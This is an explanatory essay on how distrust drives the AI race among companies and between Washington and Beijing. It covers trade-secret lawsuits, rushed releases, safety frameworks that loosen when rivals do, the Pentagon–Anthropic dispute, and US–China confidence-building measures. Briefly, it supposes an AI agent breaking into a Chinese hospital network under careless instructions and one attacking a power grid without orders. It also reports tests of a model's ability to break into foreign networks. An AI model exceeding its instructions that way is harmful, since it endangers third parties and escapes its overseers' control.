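A company that thinks a departing employee took its secrets can go to court. The clearest outcome so far came from a dispute over self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving Google in January 2016 to found a start-up, which Uber soon bought. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, sued Uber in 2017. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received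 an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him.

Elon Musk's company xAI has had more trouble proving its case against OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued the engineer Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described misconduct by former xAI employees but not by OpenAI. She let xAI file a new version. When an engineer takes files to China, suspicious American officials could likewise distinguish the engineer's conduct from the new employer's.

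Companies also restrict rivals' access to their models, much as states restrict exports. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of use. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Musk later acknowledged in court that xAI had trained its own models partly by using OpenAI's. So American companies do to each other some of what they accuse Chinese laboratories of doing, though Anthropic's complaints about China involve thousands of fake accounts.

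### Fear of Google DeepMind

Musk's other lawsuit, over OpenAI's move away from its origins as a charity, made years of private emails public. The equivalent papers on relations between Washington and Beijing are still closed, so these emails are some of the best evidence of what people in an AI race feared when they made their decisions.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop AI development, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In December 2015, shortly before OpenAI's public announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind planned large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind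 won.

The founders soon feared each other as well. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He said they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. That December he said the company had a zero percent chance of being relevant compared with Google unless it changed dramatically.

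At the trial in spring 2026, Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. The jury found that he had sued too late. Musk's testimony supported his own case, and both sides chose which emails to emphasise, but the emails were written years before the suit. They show that the fear of DeepMind was real, but don't establish that it was justified.

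Distrust helped create several competing AI companies instead of a single safer laboratory. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, the same year he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about. Distrust was not the only motive, since the founders also wanted money and influence.

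### "Code red"

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because they saw ChatGPT as a threat to Google's search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that one employee who had tested Bard called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that a manager responsible for AI principles overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. She said more senior leaders had made the final decision. Google described Bard as an experiment.

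OpenAI seems to have hurried for similar reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety in 2024 because executives wanted to release it before Google's annual conference. OpenAI released it the day before the conference began. The company said it had not cut corners on safety.

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red". He delayed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped but that the model had been in development for months. Similarly, after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman promised to "pull up some releases", but he had already promised the first model that followed, o3-mini, for the end of that month.

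These cases show that a rival's release can change what a company works on and how long it tests. They are weaker evidence of distrust, since a company that fully trusted its competitors would still not want to lose customers to them. The reduction in safety in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model occurs here even though the companies do not fear being attacked.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

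Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the protections they will have in place before releasing a dangerous model. Several let a company do less if a competitor does less.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent much less of the harm once a dangerous system is widely available.

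Relaxing OpenAI's rules is reasonable if the competitor's model gives criminals everything that OpenAI's would. But the least careful company then sets the baseline for the others, and staying slightly above it may not be safe. The clause also relies on OpenAI's judgment of the competitor's safeguards, which OpenAI cannot fully inspect. If OpenAI underestimates them, it could relax its rules in response to a danger that does not exist.

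Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, though a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop even if others continued. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

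Anthropic still says it will delay development if both its lead and the risk of catastrophe are significant. That commitment would not apply to a company in a close race, where Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less explicit. It calls some protections "recommendations for the industry collectively", because they may help society only if every relevant organisation adopts them. Critics can fairly say that all three companies have given themselves an excuse. The companies can answer that a promise they would break under pressure is worth little, and that stating the condition in advance is more honest. With these frameworks, the companies have put the last step of the feedback loop into written policy by accepting a rival's conduct as a reason to give up restraint.

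### Where the comparison with states fails

Herz's groups arm because they have no authority above them, whereas companies are subject to courts. A court can make a company hand over its emails, forbid it to use stolen designs or order it to pay for them, and no court could do that to Washington or Beijing. A company that loses a race may lose its investors' money, but its staff can find other jobs and a competitor can buy what is left. Being exploited therefore usually harms a company much less than it harms a state, so a company should need less trust to cooperate. But people who believe, as OpenAI's founders did, that the first superintelligence will decide the world's future think much more is at stake.

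Courts also protect property much better than they protect the public from a race. Waymo could sue over its files, but nobody could sue Google merely for rushing Bard out. Regulators could fill that gap. In August 2026 the Trump administration told the leading American developers that the government would review new models for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the reviews exempt open models, including many Chinese ones, so an American company can still argue that the rules hold back only careful developers. Competition law is another difficulty, because companies that agreed to slow down could face an antitrust case, while rival states are free to make the same agreement.

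### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude shows distrust between a government and a company on the same side of the rivalry with China. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, but Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

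Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet address what AI could do with data about Americans. Even if both sides were sincere, neither could guarantee its future conduct, which is the problem Jervis identified between states. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic said it could not access a model on classified networks. Nvidia had nearly the same dispute with China's internet regulator over the H20 chip.

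On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits, but he later admitted the timing had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Any company that insists on a restriction has to expect a competitor to take its place.

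Anthropic sued the government, which a foreign supplier in China's position would have had little hope of doing successfully. In March, Judge Lin, who had dismissed xAI's complaint a month earlier, blocked the government's measures and called them illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

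The government kept pressing contractors. In mid-July, according to ChinaTechNews, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest contractors, warning that they could lose their Pentagon business unless all their software for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now.

The NSA had kept using Mythos throughout. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, so the Chinese officials who feared it would be used offensively had some grounds for concern. One recently departed official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". The military's need for Mythos evidently outweighed its distrust of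 the company, and that need came partly from fear of falling behind other countries.

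## Attempts to reduce distrust and what they have achieved

Anthropic could take its dispute with the Pentagon to court, but China and the United States can only try to convince each other directly that they mean no harm. These attempts also test whether distrust and racing feed each other, because reassurance should calm a rival that is arming out of fear but not one that is really hostile.

### Hotlines, notices and inspections in the Cold War

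A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, meant to reduce secrecy and misreading between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union tried many, often after a scare. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Khrushchev could take half a day to reach President Kennedy. The next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link.

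American and Soviet leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American planes flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria. The hotline may have kept Moscow from misreading the flights, but it did not resolve the two governments' conflicting aims.

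The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea had similar limits. It forbade mock attacks on the other side's ships, and officers from both navies met regularly to review complaints, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Serious incidents became rarer. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, which rules against accidents could not have prevented.

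NATO, the Warsaw Pact and Europe's neutral states agreed in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they extended the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. This was a large change for Moscow, which had treated inspection as spying since 1955, when it rejected President Eisenhower's plan for each side to photograph the other from the air. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, but inspectors would learn much less from visiting a data centre.

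These measures did not stop the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about tenfold between 1963 and 1986, with the hotline in place throughout. Distrust fell mainly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning an attack would have wanted to keep those tanks, so withdrawing them was credible evidence of peaceful intent. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, which gave him a reason to cut forces whatever he thought of the West. The Cold War record supports using hotlines and notices to prevent accidents that both sides fear, but the two sides agreed to intrusive inspection only once a Soviet leader wanted better relations.

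### What Washington and Beijing had tried before

The closest thing to a measured result between China and the United States concerns hacking. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and just after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The US government later threatened sanctions as well. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. If the promise had any effect, it did so alongside threats, which fits the deterrence model at least as well as the spiral model.

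Beijing has also cut off communication to show displeasure. It suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, including those on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. American officials say Chinese officials compare crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed, because American forces might operate closer to China if they felt safer. For the same reason, China might not answer a new hotline for AI incidents.

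American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but held no second round under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. Neither government can check the other's compliance. The statement also covers only the final decision, so an AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack could still mislead the person deciding whether to launch.

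A made-up example shows why such a statement should change few minds. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and that 90% of benign governments and 80% of hostile ones would sign the statement. If the rival signs, the chance that it is benign rises from 50% to only 53%. If the rival instead accepts an inspection that 60% of benign governments but 5% of hostile ones would accept, the chance rises to 92%.

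### The "super intelligence" dialogue

In September 2026 American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss the proposal, and said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Earlier that month, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Both remarks could be sincere, since a government that fears losing a race has even more reason to fear an accident during it.

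President Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the meeting as launching the AI dialogue while leaving technology competition unresolved. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' accounts of these meetings differ in several places:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
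| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |
| New rules, in Shenzhen | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but opposed global regulation | Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks |

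The difference in names is probably harmless, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The September texts otherwise match closely, and both the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) include the incident channel.

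The agreement on military decisions is less certain. Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, as covering only major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The narrower version would allow a system that automatically shoots down incoming drones, which the first version would prohibit.

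Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said only that AI in general should stay under human control. The leaders may have made a spoken promise that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark as one about military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Beijing could easily deny a promise it never published, and outsiders cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its attack.

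### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments had already held one exchange on AI before the White House summit. China's commerce ministry said it took place during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

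It is unclear whether that exchange happened. Xinhua did not mention a session of the dialogue in its account of Shenzhen, and Bessent did not mention one when he described the talks on CNBC. There appears to be no public report of a separate session by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

The incident channel is also mostly undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network because someone gave it careless instructions, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States. A quick warning could stop them from treating it as an attack.

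A state gives up almost nothing by agreeing to such a channel, so a hostile state could agree as easily as a benign one. Using it is riskier, because a government that reports its own side's failure admits a weakness and may have to pay for the damage. The other side can also check the alert against what it finds in its own systems. The first honest alert would therefore be much better evidence of good intentions than the agreement itself. But a hostile state could still report small accidents to earn trust while keeping quiet about a deliberate attack.

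The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts say the chip curbs will test the improvement in relations. Chinese officials would probably learn more about Washington's intentions from the rule, which costs American companies sales, than from a remark on television.

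### Autonomous weapons and the Manchester Compact

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

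Governments that agree to draft rules do not commit to giving up any weapon. The conference also works by consensus, so a government can take part now and block the result later. A government can also support a ban but define the banned weapons narrowly. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still build almost anything it had planned.

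Rules on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify even with a precise definition of such weapons. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval under one software setting and attack without approval under another, and its owner could change the setting after inspectors left. Limits on the number or size of drones would be easier to verify, but they would also restrict drones under full human control.

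Britain's plan covers AI more widely. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

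The independent checks could make the compact more than a statement of principles if someone had the power to carry them out, but governments may not want to grant that power. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Britain has not offered much restraint either. *Business Quarter*'s *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI that Britain and the United States refused to sign, but its signature is weak evidence of restraint because the declaration was not binding.

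### The case for modest steps

Erica Lonergan argues for judging the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. She thinks they might help by reducing secrecy and making a crisis less likely to escalate by accident.

Her argument applies even if China and the United States do not become friendlier. Both already worry about AI's effect on nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 paper on military AI. Two states that correctly regard each other as hostile can still want to avoid a war that neither chose. A government learns little about its rival's intentions from measures that are easy to adopt, but such measures can still be useful if they correct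 a false alarm.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking before they need it. This is sensible, since Cold War naval officers already knew each other and the rules when an incident happened. But Beijing has repeatedly broken off talks because of disputes over Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Washington to avoid "major disruptions" over the island, so the habit may not hold in a crisis.

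The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might want a warning about an American model that spreads rumours about the party, while American officials would consider much of that free speech. A short list of incidents that both fear, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid without orders, would avoid this disagreement.

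### Trading knowledge for restraint

In a more ambitious proposal, the laggard in a technology race would agree not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader would share other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this exchange between two rivals that both gain from research but also face the risk of accidents.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works badly in this model. If the leader pays every year, the laggard falls further behind, and once it can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard able to return to the race, and that threat gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its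 promise.

The deal also avoids duplicated research, and the laggard can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. It can work even when neither side can fully check what the other is doing. But when the rewards for winning are high, the deal fails if the gap between them is too large, because the leader has little need for it, or too small, because the laggard presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. Nobody has measured whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is in the right range.

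Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build a bomb, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped, since a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. They also note the criticism that civilian help has spread weapons technology. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

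Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s, partly in return for a Russian promise to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine has been cited as a country persuaded by the offer of civilian help, but its case now looks more like a warning that a government giving up a powerful technology has to trust the other side's later leaders as well as the ones who signed.

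AI would make the bargain harder because it is a general-purpose technology. Reactor fuel must be processed further before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can watch for that, but knowledge that improves a civilian coding model may immediately improve its ability to attack networks. American policy is also moving away from such a bargain, with tighter limits on rented chips and a campaign against distillation. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a very small version of the bargain, though a rival can learn from even a good test what the tester's own models can do.

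### Could talks help a hostile rival?

Sceptics fear that a hostile government can use talks to gain time or concessions while it keeps building. The Soviet Union did something like this with biological weapons. In 1972 it signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections, and then it secretly expanded its programme. The treaty restrained the countries that complied and misled them about what the Soviet Union was doing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

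The same worry about China has milder versions. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Beijing could use AI diplomacy to weaken the American position. A government may also hesitate to sanction companies or tighten export controls if doing so could jeopardize a summit. Trump's approval of H200 sales after he met Xi in 2025 might be an example, though Nvidia had also lobbied against the controls.

The events of November 2026 are evidence against this worry. The United States announced its new rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting and did not withdraw it. American officials also seem to have promised nothing in the dialogue that would slow their laboratories. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Soviet precedent is more relevant to any future treaty that limits models or weapons without inspections.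 A hotline leaves both sides free to prepare for the worst, so a rival gains much less by abusing it than by violating such a treaty.

Beijing could be just as sceptical. A Chinese official might think Washington uses safety talks to look responsible while cutting China off from chips. If both governments think this way, each may treat the other's willingness to talk as a trick. The players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment were often too wary to cooperate even without a history of broken promises.

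### Ten weeks of evidence

In early December 2026, the dialogue and incident channel were only about ten weeks old, and neither government had reported using the channel. This quiet start is weak evidence about whether the channel works. If serious AI incidents between the two countries happened at random about once a year, there would be an over 80% chance of having none in ten weeks, even if the channel were useless.

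Tighter chip controls, arguments about distillation and preparations for a trade deal also came in the same weeks. Tariff cuts might therefore explain any improvement in relations better than the AI talks would, and the chip rule could be to blame if relations worsened. Historians could compare the years before and after the 1972 naval agreement because the navies had recorded many incidents in both periods. There is no similar public record of AI incidents between China and the United States, so a later fall in the number of incidents would be hard to recognise.

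Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the officials responsible for the channel, publish a shared definition of an incident, or put the promise about military decisions in writing. Even an insincere government could easily take these steps, but they would give each side specific commitments to hold the other to. Better evidence would come from a real incident in which one side sent a warning and the other changed its response because of it, though internal records may be the only proof that the warning caused the change.
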